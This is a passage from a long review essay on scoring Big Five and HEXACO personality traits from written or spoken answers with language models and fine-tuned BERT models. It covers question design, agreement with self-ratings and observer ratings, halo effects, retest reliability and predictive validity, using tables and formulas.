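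Several explanations could reconcile this with the other two studies. Career questions are more relevant to personality than they sound. People high in Openness tend to prefer artistic and research work, and sociable people tend to prefer jobs with a lot of human contact, so asking someone what work they would enjoy, and why, can produce plenty of statements about both traits. If the score depends on narrative units, a question can work well whatever its author meant it to measure. The generic prompts in Chawota and colleagues' research may have produced fewer narrative units.

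The sample is also too small to show that the two kinds of question are equally good. With 133 people, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value from 0.19 to 0.49. Reliably telling a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.30 would require about 1,200 people in each group. Since all 133 had answered the career questions, the results for trait-specific questions presumably come from other people, who may have differed in how much they wrote.

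The exception for emotional intelligence suggests that a model trained on answers to one set of questions may learn patterns that don't appear in answers to another. *Using Large Language Models to Advance the Development and Practice*, a dissertation from George Mason University, also found that the writing prompt and the training sample significantly affect how accurately a language model predicts self-ratings.

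Li's result may also not apply to HEXACO Agreeableness, because people can describe their ideal job at length without mentioning anyone who treated them badly.

### Why programs agree so well with readers

The highest figure in Chawota and colleagues' research, an average correlation of 0.83, came from models trained to predict readers' direct ratings of the written narratives, not the writers' self-ratings. Readers' ratings are easier to predict because they depend only on the text, while self-ratings also draw on years of behaviour that the writer never mentioned.

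An employment chatbot study shows the same contrast with zero-shot scoring. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, compared scores from the language model Llama 3.1 and three human raters on the same typed answers from 130 students and 88 working adults. The model's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.68 for the students and 0.73 for the working adults, but with self-ratings at only 0.20 and 0.22. The human raters' scores correlated with self-ratings about as weakly, at 0.23 and 0.17.

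If a program knows nothing about people's self-ratings beyond what readers noticed, its expected correlation with self-ratings is a product:

$$r_{\text{program, self}} = r_{\text{program, readers}} \times r_{\text{readers, self}}$$

A program that matches readers at 0.83, when the readers match self-ratings at 0.25, should therefore match self-ratings at about 0.21.

### Eighteen questions for Neuroticism

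*Predicting neuroticism with open-ended response using natural language processing* (Yoon, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested each question separately. Psychologists and other specialists wrote 66 questions based on personality theory and cut them to 18 after expert review and a pilot study. Then 425 Korean adults answered all 18 by video interview, text chat or online survey, giving about four sentences per answer. They also completed a 173-item personality questionnaire.

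For each question, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned KoBERT, a Korean version of BERT, to classify people as below average, average or above average in Neuroticism. Always guessing "above average", the largest group, would have been right 38% of the time.

| Question | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Do you frequently compare yourself to others? | 48% |
| How do you feel about someone you may have hurt unintentionally? | 46% |
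| Please share any negative feelings or thoughts | 46% |
| Why do you have difficulty trusting friends or associates? | 42% |
| Is there anything unusual in your actions or thoughts? | 42% |
| How do you feel and think when you meet new experiences? | 41% |

(The wording here is slightly shortened.) The first three questions were the best and the last three were the worst. Five graduate students in clinical and counselling psychology, who also read one answer at a time, averaged 47%.

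The ranking makes psychological sense, since worry and low mood are central to Neuroticism. But the best question, about comparing oneself to others, was written to measure antagonism, and one written for Neuroticism, about acting on one's mood, did only moderately well. Evidently, questions need to be tested even when an expert has judged what they measure.

Chance could also have produced much of this ranking. With 425 people, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 18 questions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and worst would differ by about 9 points on average, and the actual difference was 7. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, because the same people answered every question, which would make the expected difference smaller. The question about negative feelings was also among the three best for depressivity and dependency,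 but both are parts of Neuroticism and were scored from the same answers. The ranking needs to be tested on new people before anyone relies on it.

Yoon and colleagues did not combine the answers, so their figures measure prediction from one short answer, which was weak. For depressivity, predictions from the worst question were slightly worse than always guessing the largest group.

### Thin answers to a chatbot

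Sylvara and colleagues built their chatbot from an interview that human interviewers had already used with 203 working adults in Switzerland. It has 15 questions about past behaviour at work, three for each Big Five trait. The Swiss participants spoke 166 words per answer on average, while the chatbot's users typed 48, which would have put a typical answer just under the 50-word minimum that Dai and colleagues set. Human ratings of the answers correlated with self-ratings as follows:

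| Trait | Human interview | Chatbot, students | Chatbot, working adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Openness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Sylvara and colleagues suggest that the short answers gave raters too little information. This is plausible, but length was not the only difference. The Swiss interviewers rated people they could see and hear, and the participants were practising for real job applications and expected feedback. Their questionnaire, like the interview, also asked specifically about behaviour at work. The 0.39 for Agreeableness is uncertain because Sylvara and colleagues elsewhere quote 0.18 from the original study of these interviews.

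Comparing traits within each group gives little evidence that answer length determined how accurate the ratings were. The students wrote their longest answers to the questions about emotional stability, about 51 words each on average, yet the ratings of that trait were among the least accurate.

Openness fell furthest. Sylvara and colleagues explain this drop separately, noting that the interview was designed around a version of the trait that emphasises intellect, while the chatbot users' questionnaire defined Openness differently. Even a well-written question can fail if it targets a different version of the trait than the questionnaire measures.

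The chatbot repeated its question when people asked for clarification, and it accepted short answers without asking for more. Sylvara and colleagues recommend follow-up questions for people who say too little. Typing to a chatbot can still produce good scores, since *Beyond Scales and Essays* reports that chatbot interviews and short essays both agreed well with questionnaires.

### Where more text stops helping

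Few researchers have tested how shortening the same people's answers affects the accuracy of predictions. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave GPT-4o mini about 100 tokens, 1,000 tokens or the full transcript of the Kent State interviews. With 100 tokens, most correlations with self-ratings were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, correlations reached 0.22 for Agreeableness and 0.21 for Conscientiousness, and they were no higher with the full transcripts.

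The results seem to level off somewhere below 1,000 words, but the doubts about the self-ratings in this dataset apply here too. Shortening the transcripts may also have changed their subject matter. According to *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the interviews began by asking people to list everything they did the day before. If the shortest version kept the opening of each transcript, the model rated people from that list of activities.

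*Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub* (2021) found a levelling off at a similar length of text when it tested three earlier scoring methods on software developers' writing. Scores from fewer than 100 words were unreliable, and for most traits they stopped changing significantly between 600 and 1,200 words. Scores that have stopped changing can still be inaccurate.

More text may not help if it contains little about the trait. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models fill in a Big Five questionnaire as particular Facebook users would. Giving the models more of a user's posts did not steadily reduce their error. GPT-4's error stayed fairly stable, and the smaller models' fluctuated. Even with all of a user's posts, the models were not consistently more accurate than with none.

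At the other extreme, a few words can be enough when the question asks directly about what is being measured. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their depression and worry by picking words from a list or by writing their own words, phrases or a longer text. In 145 new participants, scores from all four formats correlated with rating scales at 0.60 to 0.79. Depression and worry were measured as current states, which people can report more directly than traits, and the questions and rating scales covered nearly the same thing. Many people in the training data also had a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, so the models had many clear examples to learn from.

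For traits, several answers about different situations should be worth more than one long answer, because each situation has its own accidents. The formula for averaging several models applies to answers as well. Suppose the score from one answer correlates with self-ratings at 0.20, and the scores from any two answers correlate with each other at 0.20. Averaging the answers would then give:

| Number of answers | Correlation with self-ratings |
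|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.39 |
| 24 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0.45 |

These inputs are invented but realistic, and the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The first few answers help a lot, but going from 12 to 24 answers adds only 0.02.

With better questions, far fewer answers may be needed. If each answer's score correlated with self-ratings at 0.25, the combined score from six answers would correlate at 0.43. Answers to well-aimed questions would probably also be more alike. If their scores correlated with each other at 0.30, six answers would reach 0.39, which is still as good as twelve of the weaker answers.

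### Three questions compared

Suppose the same delivery driver answers three questions: a generic one about the job, one written for Openness, and one written for HEXACO Agreeableness. The questions and answers are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Tell us about a time you helped your team. | Two drivers were ill before Christmas, so I took half of their parcels and finished at nine. Everyone got their deliveries and my manager was pleased. |
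| What have you looked into recently just because you were curious, and where did it lead? | I wondered why some old maps have east at the top. I read two books about it and redrew my route that way. It was useless, but I enjoyed it. |
| Think of someone who treated you unfairly and whom you still had to see. What did you do, and how do you get on now? | A colleague blamed me for a broken parcel. I shouted at him in front of everyone. That was two years ago and we still only talk about work. |

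The first answer shows that the driver works hard, at least when the team is short-staffed. It gives almost no evidence about Openness or HEXACO Agreeableness, because a driver could have written it regardless of how curious or patient they were.

The second gives evidence for three facets of Openness. The reading shows Inquisitiveness, the redrawn route shows Creativity, and enjoying something useless hints at Unconventionality. Someone low in Openness might reply that they had looked up the price of tyres. The question leaves the subject open, so people's choices can differ widely, and a program needs those differences. Yoon and colleagues' question about new experiences is easier to answer in general terms, since almost anyone can write that they enjoy them.

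The third answer contains an outburst and a two-year grudge, which point to low Patience and low Forgivingness. The part about how the two get on now matters because a person can lose their temper and forgive the next day. The answer contains little about Gentleness or Flexibility, so a full assessment would need other questions. One hiring chatbot, described in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (2025), asks a separate question for every facet.

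Answers about real events are harder to compare because people have faced different provocations. Staying calm after a parcel arrives broken is easier than after being cheated out of one's savings. A researcher could instead describe the same insult to everyone and ask what they would do, but then people would be predicting behaviour that may never happen.

One good question would not be enough for Agreeableness either. Raters' judgements based on Zhang and colleagues' single question about annoyance correlated with self-ratings at only 0.25. If the ratings of any two such answers correlated at 0.30, combining the ratings of four answers about different provocations would raise the correlation with self-ratings to about 0.36.

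## Do text-based scores measure the trait they are named after?

Better questions bring text-based scores closer to self-ratings, but a score can agree with self-rated Agreeableness and still measure something else. The program might respond to how patient the writer sounds, or to a pleasant tone that would raise the score for any trait. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 articles to check whether automatic estimates keep the properties of the original traits. Their accuracy figures come only from studies that reported separate training, validation and test data.

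### The writer, or the impression the writer makes?

*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people and related 52 LIWC word categories to the Big Five. On average, the categories together explained 5.1% of the variance in self-ratings (a correlation of about 0.23) and 38.5% of the variance in observer ratings (about 0.62). The strongest single categories correlated at 0.08 to 0.14 with self-ratings and at 0.18 to 0.39 with observer ratings.

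People's choice of words therefore predicts others' ratings of them much better than their self-ratings. Only 20 of the 260 possible links between the five traits and 52 word categories held for both kinds of rating. These 20 are the "kernel of truth" in the title. Observers may be relying on a stereotype when they link a kind of word to a trait but people who rate themselves high on that trait don't use such words more.

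Chance may account for part of the 38.5%. In a sample of 500 people, 52 categories with no real connection to a trait would still explain about 10% of its variance unless the researchers corrected for this. The share is larger in smaller samples, and samples with observer ratings tend to be small because the ratings are expensive to collect. But the same gap appears with single categories, which don't have the problem of many categories adding up by chance.

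The same pattern appears when language models score HEXACO traits. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score transcripts of video interviews that 685 people recorded for a fictitious management traineeship. The interview resembled the one in the AVI-Personality dataset but had eight questions, one for each facet of Extraversion and Conscientiousness. Participants rated themselves on a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, and four trained observers rated each participant from the videos. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same interviews, once to predict the observers' ratings and once to predict self-ratings.

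| Program | Extraversion, observers | Extraversion, self | Conscientiousness, observers | Conscientiousness, self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 10% | 8% | none |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 18% | 11% | none |
| Trained network | 36% | 9% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-4, one score per facet | 55% | 35% | 41% | 14% |

The figures are shares of variance explained, and every program came closer to the observers than to the participants themselves. "Variance explained" is stricter here than a squared correlation, though. Zhang and colleagues calculated

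$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where ŷ is the program's score, y is the rating and ȳ is the average rating. Like mean squared error, this measure penalizes scores that are too high, too low or too spread out, even if they rank people well. The result is negative when giving everyone the average rating would have been more accurate, and the table shows such results as "none".

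Expanding the squared error makes it possible to work back to the correlation:

$$r = \frac{R^2 s_y^2 + s_p^2 + d^2}{2\, s_p\, s_y}$$

Here s<sub>p</sub> and s<sub>y</sub> are the standard deviations of the program's scores and of the ratings, and d is the difference between their averages. With the values Zhang and colleagues report, GPT-4's Extraversion scores correlated at about 0.75 with the observers' ratings and at about 0.53 with self-ratings. These correlations differ, but by less than the figures of 53% and 18% suggest. For self-rated Conscientiousness, the formula gives only an upper limit of 0.38. So although GPT-4 "explained none of the variance", its scores may still have been weakly related to how conscientious people considered themselves.

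The last row of the table supports this. In that version, the prompt named the facet behind each question, GPT-4 rated each facet, and the researchers averaged the four facet scores. GPT-4's scores explained 14% of the variance in self-rated Conscientiousness and 35% in self-rated Extraversion. The Extraversion result corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.59, about as high as the 0.56 for close acquaintances in Lee and Ashton's data. The same change made GPT-3.5's scores worse at predicting self-ratings, so it does not reliably improve prediction.

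### Are the programs wrong, or the self-ratings?

One explanation for the gap is that the program and the observers have the same limited information. Sylvara and colleagues draw on the psychologist David Funder's theory that accurate judgement requires four things: the person does something relevant to the trait, the judge is in a position to see it, the judge notices it, and the judge interprets it correctly. A better program can improve only the last two.

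A model trained on observers' ratings learns to predict how observers see a person. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, built models from three samples of mock interviews with a total of 1,073 people. They found stronger evidence of validity for models trained on interviewers' ratings than for models trained on self-ratings. According to Sylvara and colleagues, the two kinds of rating in that research correlated at 0.07 for Conscientiousness and at no more than 0.29 for any trait. With so little overlap, a model that learns to predict one kind of rating well learns little about the other.

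The other explanation is that the self-ratings are wrong, because people flatter themselves or honestly misjudge themselves. In real hiring, *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* found less social desirability bias (the tendency to give answers that make one look good) in chatbot scores than in questionnaire scores. *On Text-based Personality Computing* recommends treating both questionnaires and models as imperfect measures and reporting the reliability and validity of each.

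Lee and Ashton's data allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap flawed self-ratings could explain. If self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would correlate with the true trait at the square root of their correlation with each other. That square root is 0.75 for Extraversion and 0.72 for Conscientiousness, so even the scores of a program that measured these traits perfectly would correlate with self-ratings at only about 0.7.

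But this limit is still far above the 0.23 for word categories and InterviewBERT's average of 0.37. The limit could be lower if friends share some of a person's illusions, for instance because they believe what the person tells them. It would have to be much lower for flawed self-ratings to be the main reason these figures are low. Missing information in the answers is more likely to be the main cause.

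GPT-4's Extraversion scores don't quite fit this explanation either. If they reflected only what the observers noticed, the observers' own ratings would need to correlate with self-ratings at about 0.71 (0.53 divided by 0.75). The AVI-Personality raters reached only 0.42 from a single answer. The observers here saw more and probably did better, but 0.71 would be extraordinarily high for strangers. GPT-4's scores may also reflect details that match how people see themselves and that the observers missed or gave less weight.

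Ratings by acquaintances would be a useful third standard, because they draw on behaviour outside the interview. If a program's scores agreed closely with observers' ratings but hardly at all with acquaintances' ratings, the program would be measuring the impression people made in the interview.

An employer who only wants to replace human raters may not care which explanation is right. Scoring all 685 interviews took 31 annotators more than 1,400 hours and cost over 10,000 euros, while the language models took less than four hours and cost under 50 euros. But the models are replacing a rater's opinion of the applicant, formed from eight answers.

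### Do the scores keep the traits apart?

To check discriminant validity, psychologists measure several traits with several methods and compare the correlations. If a program's scores for different traits correlate almost as strongly as scores for the same trait from different methods, much of what the program's scores have in common comes from the program itself.

*How well can an AI chatbot infer personality* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in a study of 1,444 students. Each student talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and completed a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Models trained on the questionnaire scores predicted the traits from the students' typed answers. In the test sample, the models' scores correlated with the questionnaire scores for the same trait at 0.48 on average, while the models' scores for different traits correlated with one another at 0.35.

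The 0.35 is less concerning when compared with Big Five questionnaires. According to Lee and Ashton, about half of the correlations between different traits on widely used Big Five questionnaires range from 0.20 to 0.40 or higher. Fan and colleagues' program therefore separated the traits somewhat less well than a typical questionnaire does, but it still distinguished between them. *Beyond Scales and Essays* reports the same weak separation in scores from the chatbot interviews and short essays of 189 people.

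HEXACO is a harder test because its questionnaire scales correlate only weakly with each other. Dai and colleagues predicted all six traits for another 11,433 applicants, and five pairs of predicted traits correlated above 0.20. The table compares these correlations with those between self-ratings in Lee and Ashton's student sample.

| Pair of traits | Predicted from answers | HEXACO questionnaire |
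|---|---|---|
| Openness and Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.20 or less |
| Openness and Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.20 or less |
| Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Honesty-Humility and Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 or less |
| Extraversion and Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.20 or less |

Dai and colleagues describe the strong correlations among their predicted traits as consistent with earlier research. This is true for Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness, but not for the other four pairs. In Lee and Ashton's much larger online sample, Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness were again the only pair correlated above 0.20.

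Job applicants may differ from students and online volunteers. If some applicants exaggerate all their good qualities and others don't, even their questionnaire scores will correlate more strongly than usual. The fairest comparison would be with self-ratings from the same applicants. Still, a correlation of 0.43 is high for two traits that are nearly unrelated in other samples.

### How a good impression can raise several scores at once

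Suppose the café worker had reported the same Saturday without any enthusiasm:

> The baker was ill. I came in at five and used a bread recipe I had not made before. We opened on time.

The evidence about Openness has hardly changed, since the worker still tried an unfamiliar recipe, but the cheerful phrases "mad rush" and "happy to help" are gone. A program that responds to enthusiasm would lower its score for Openness, and probably for Extraversion and Agreeableness too. When a human judge lets one favourable impression influence every rating, psychologists call it a halo effect.

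A program can acquire a halo effect in several ways. If it learns from observers' ratings, it will copy any halo in them. If it learns from self-ratings, it may learn to predict every desirable trait from a glowing style, provided that applicants who praise themselves on the questionnaire also write glowing answers. A zero-shot model is given no scored examples, but it can pick up a halo from its training text, which contains many descriptions of likeable people with several virtues at once.

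If two scores each consist of a shared part and an unrelated part, and the shared part makes up the same proportion of the variance in both, their correlation equals that proportion. A correlation of 0.43 between predicted Openness and predicted Extraversion could therefore mean that 43% of the variance in each score comes from something that affects both.

Good agreement with self-ratings doesn't rule this out. Imagine two traits that correlate at 0.15, and answers that reveal only what the traits have in common. The best prediction of either trait would then use that common part alone. It would correlate with self-ratings at

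$$\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$$

for both traits, which is slightly better than InterviewBERT's average. Yet the program would give everyone the same relative position on the two traits. It would be unable to tell an open introvert from a conventional extravert.

The correlations between InterviewBERT's predicted traits look more like the result of two impressions, one of an energetic person with ideas and one of a modest, cooperative person, than of a single good impression. If a single good impression explained them all, the desirable traits would all rise together. But predicted Openness correlated slightly negatively with predicted Agreeableness (−0.11) and Honesty-Humility (−0.10), and predicted Extraversion correlated at −0.18 with Honesty-Humility. Predicted Conscientiousness correlated positively with all five other traits, so it seems to be raised by both impressions.

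Answer length doesn't explain the link between Openness and Extraversion either, because longer answers went with slightly higher predicted Extraversion (a correlation of 0.15) but had practically no correlation with predicted Openness (−0.01). The link more plausibly comes from the subject of the answers. A story about persuading a team to try an unusual idea is evidence of both traits, and interview questions about solving problems and helping colleagues invite such stories.

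Sylvara and colleagues judged their own chatbot interview more harshly, concluding that the effects of the method outweighed the variance specific to each trait, even though each question targeted a single trait. Targeted questions evidently don't guarantee distinct trait scores when the answers are short.

A useful check on Dai and colleagues' data would be to correlate predicted Extraversion with self-rated Openness. If that correlation were 0.30, much of the 0.45 correlation for Openness would have little to do with curiosity or creativity.

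### Does the same person get the same score twice?

A score can change because the program rates the same words differently or because the person gives different answers. To measure both effects, Zhang and colleagues had the language models score all 685 interviews twice and invited 145 participants to repeat the interview 7 to 24 months later. The table shows the correlations between the first and second scores.

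| Program | Extraversion, same text | Extraversion, new answers | Conscientiousness, same text | Conscientiousness, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Trained network | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The trained network always gives the same text the same score, while a chat model's ratings vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues cite 0.80 as the recommended minimum reliability for selecting staff, and GPT-4 fell below that even when it rated identical text.

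New answers may also differ because the person tells another story, is in another mood or has changed since the first interview. The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 145 people. The 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.47 to 0.69 for Extraversion and from 0.24 to 0.52 for Conscientiousness.

The correction for unreliability can remove the effect of GPT-4's random variation if the same-text correlation is used as the reliability of both sets of scores. The corrected correlations are 0.75 for Extraversion (0.59 / 0.79) and 0.64 for Conscientiousness (0.39 / 0.61). These are the values expected from averaging a very large number of GPT-4 ratings per interview. Averaging only ten would give about 0.73 and 0.60. Averaged GPT-4 scores would therefore be more stable than the trained network's and fairly close in stability to questionnaire scores, since HEXACO Agreeableness has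 a correlation of 0.75 over two years.

Stable scores can still measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate how well each person performed in the interview. These ratings were the most repeatable of all, with correlations of 0.83 for the same text and 0.85 for new answers. But they explained none of the variance in professional recruiters' ratings of the same interviews, partly because GPT-4 gave many candidates similar, high scores. The recruiters' ratings are an imperfect standard too, because the two recruiters who rated each person agreed only moderately (0.56).

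Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, made GPT-4's scores more repeatable. But the scores also tended to explain less of the variance in the observers' Extraversion ratings, and at temperatures below 1 they explained none of the variance in the observers' Conscientiousness ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low temperatures can make ratings cluster around a few values, which hides differences between people. Averaging several ratings at a normal temperature seems a better way to get stable scores.

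Newer models score identical text more consistently. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave nearly the same scores each time Zhu and colleagues ran it. Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, because training the same model again can change the scores it gives. Zhu and colleagues saw this with Extraversion, so anyone who retrains a model needs to check its scores again.

There is less evidence about new answers. Fan and colleagues call the reliability of their chatbot scores acceptable overall, but they retested only 61 people. Hickman and colleagues retested 99. The results from Zhang and colleagues are still the most informative for HEXACO traits over several months, although they come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

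### What do the models respond to?

Another way to check a score is to look at which words produced it. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez did this in *Text speaks louder* (2025), using 2,479 essays in which people wrote whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to classify each writer as high or low on each Big Five trait, then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the classification.

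Integrated gradients starts from a blank input and changes it into the real text in small steps. At each step, the software calculates how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the text. For one number x<sub>i</sub> in the text's embedding, with the value b<sub>i</sub> in the blank input, the contribution to the output F is

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b+t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

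A word's influence is the sum of the contributions of all the numbers that represent it. The influences of all the words add up to the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for the blank one.

Saeteros and colleagues found that the words that most influenced the Big Five predictions formed patterns that fit psychological theory. They also analyzed posts by 8,600 members of a forum about the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular test that sorts people into 16 types and that many personality psychologists distrust. Forum members often mention their own type, so a model can classify someone correctly just by finding "INTJ" in a post. To measure this effect, they hid the type labels, which made up 1.6% of the words, and compared the results with those from hiding the same share of words at random. They concluded that such self-references cast doubt on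 the high accuracy that earlier studies reported for these posts.

Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging minds and machines*, are more pessimistic about the whole approach. They tested methods from hand-made word features to transformers on five collections of text, covering the Big Five and the Dark Triad, three antagonistic traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Despite good data and modern methods, performance stayed below what they expected from comparable fields, which they attribute to flawed assumptions in this field.

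The lexical hypothesis probably does not guarantee traces of personality in ordinary writing, and Saeteros and colleagues criticise other researchers for assuming that it does. Zhu and colleagues still make this mistake in their 2026 article, which describes the hypothesis as holding that people express meaningful aspects of personality through everyday communication. Researchers who start from that premise will tend to blame the model for a weak result, when the text may contain little about the trait.

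The two studies are compatible, because a model can rely on words that fit the trait and still be inaccurate. Many extraverts never use those words in a given essay, and some introverts do. Saeteros and colleagues' results make it less likely that the Big Five models succeeded through irrelevant quirks of the data, but they don't show how much an essay reveals about a person's Extraversion.

People can also easily find a theory that fits a list of words after seeing it. A stricter test would give psychologists the lists without their trait names and ask them to match each list to a trait. Even a perfect match would not rule out that the lists reflect stereotypes, because stereotypes about extraverts also fit the theory of Extraversion.

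The explanations that chat models write for their scores are weaker evidence still. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with the statements in the HEXACO questionnaire and found them closest to the statements for Extraversion and Conscientiousness. But the prompt had named those two traits, so almost any sensible explanation would have mentioned them. The published similarity values for GPT-4's explanations of its personality ratings are also identical to those for its explanations of its interview performance ratings. Either one set of values is a copying error, or GPT-4 explained two different judgements in nearly the same terms.

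## Do text-based scores predict what people do?

A score can fit psychological theory without helping to predict how someone will behave. Testing whether it does requires an outcome measured outside the test and a standard for judging the result. The obvious standard is the personality questionnaire, which is cheaper to score and has decades of research behind it.

### How well do questionnaires predict behaviour?

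Some of the cleanest evidence comes from economic games, in which researchers record what people choose to do with money. In a meta-analysis of such games, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) found that correlations between individual personality traits and prosocial behaviour, such as giving and cooperating, ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Even the strongest trait therefore explained only about 7% of the variance. Most of the traits that predicted behaviour were logically connected to the choices a game offers, especially the chance to exploit another player.

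Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness should predict behavior in different games. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* describes Honesty-Humility as active cooperation and HEXACO Agreeableness as reactive cooperation. The dictator game tests Honesty-Humility. Testing Agreeableness requires a game in which the other player moves first, such as the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Agreeable people should accept more stingy offers.

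Big Five Agreeableness covers parts of both. Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, pooled nearly 2,500 observations from 15 experiments and found that people high in Agreeableness behaved more prosocially, as did people high in Openness.

Openness, the trait that Dai and colleagues' program predicted best, matters less for misconduct at work, such as stealing or bullying. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (2019) reports that Honesty-Humility had the strongest relation with such conduct, followed by Conscientiousness and Agreeableness in both models. Openness and Extraversion contributed little.

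For job performance, *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* cites a meta-analysis in which sales performance correlated with Extraversion at 0.22 and with Conscientiousness at 0.31, after statistical correction. It also cites 0.67 for "psychometric tests", but that figure includes tests of mental ability and is far too high as a benchmark for personality.

The correlations are low partly because a single act, such as one decision in one game, is an unreliable measure of a trait, just as a single statement on a questionnaire is. A text-based score that correlated at 0.20 with a recorded act would predict it about as well as a typical questionnaire does.

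### Outcomes that people report themselves

Most of the favourable evidence for text-based scores uses outcomes that come from the writer or speaker. Wright and colleagues found that their models' scores for streams of thought and video diaries predicted daily behaviour and mental health. According to the University of Michigan news release, these outcomes included emotions, stress, social behaviour, and whether people had a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment.

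When one person supplies both the text and the outcome, the two can agree for reasons unrelated to behaviour. The text may simply contain the outcome, as when someone mentions their therapist in a diary. People also differ in how gloomily they describe their lives, whatever those lives are like. Suppose this habit correlates at 0.45 with the text-based score and at 0.45 with the reported outcome, and nothing else connects the two. They will still correlate at

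$$0.45 \times 0.45 \approx 0.20$$

which is as high as the benchmark for a questionnaire and a recorded act.

Text predicts self-rated well-being better when people describe their well-being than when they list what they do. In *Doing well-being* (2022), Nilsson, Hellryd and Kjell had 284 British adults list their activities from the day before, about 14 each. A language model's predictions from these lists were not significantly related to the participants' self-rated well-being. In a second study, 295 people listed activities that they thought reflected their well-being and gave words describing it. The activities correlated with self-ratings at 0.17 to 0.33, and the descriptive words at 0.39 to 0.63. The words agree better with the ratings because both express a person's opinion of their own well-being.

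Clinical interviews are a somewhat more independent outcome because a trained interviewer makes the judgement. Ringwald and colleagues compared their diary scores with interviews that clinical psychology trainees conducted with the same 108 people.

| Problem scored from the diaries | Correlation with the interviewer's rating of the same problem |
|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 0.54 |
| Disinhibition (acting on impulse) | 0.32 |
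| Detachment (withdrawing from others) | 0.28 |
| Antagonism | below 0.15 |
| Anankastia (rigid self-control) | below 0.15 |

The interviews took place before the diaries, so the scores identified existing problems and didn't predict new ones. The interviewers also relied largely on what people told them.

Antagonism is the problem closest to low Agreeableness and low Honesty-Humility, so the mismatch between its text-based scores and the interviews matters most for HEXACO. People's own daily ratings of their antagonism didn't match the interviews either, so the failure isn't specific to language models. But the text-based scores reflected a milder form of antagonism than those ratings did. People with high text-based scores were less narcissistic and less impulsive than people who rated themselves as antagonistic. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people admit to antagonistic behaviour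 when asked directly but don't bring it up when they talk about their day.

The Disinhibition scores seem to reflect distress at least as much as impulsiveness. They correlated at 0.50 with the interviewers' ratings of negative emotion, more strongly than with the interviewers' ratings of disinhibition itself. Their correlation with harmful drinking and drug use was 0.18, which was not significant, although in a sample this small the true value could be as high as 0.36. In one explanation, GPT-5 treated drinking alone when feeling low as a sign of negative emotion and not of disinhibition, which is weak evidence of a possible reason.

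### What does text add to a questionnaire?

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction that a new measure brings when one already has another. If a questionnaire (q) and a text-based score (t) both predict an outcome (y), adding the text-based score raises the variance explained by

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{ty} - r_{qy}\,r_{qt})^2}{1 - r_{qt}^2}$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation the text-based score would have with the outcome if it carried no relevant information beyond the questionnaire. Suppose both measures correlate with the outcome at 0.20 and with each other at 0.40. The product is then 0.08, and adding the text-based score to the questionnaire raises the variance explained from 4% to 5.7%, equivalent to a combined correlation of 0.24. Moderate agreement with self-ratings helps here, because a text-based score that agreed perfectly with the questionnaire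 would add nothing. But the gain is small, and a study would need about 430 people to detect it reliably.

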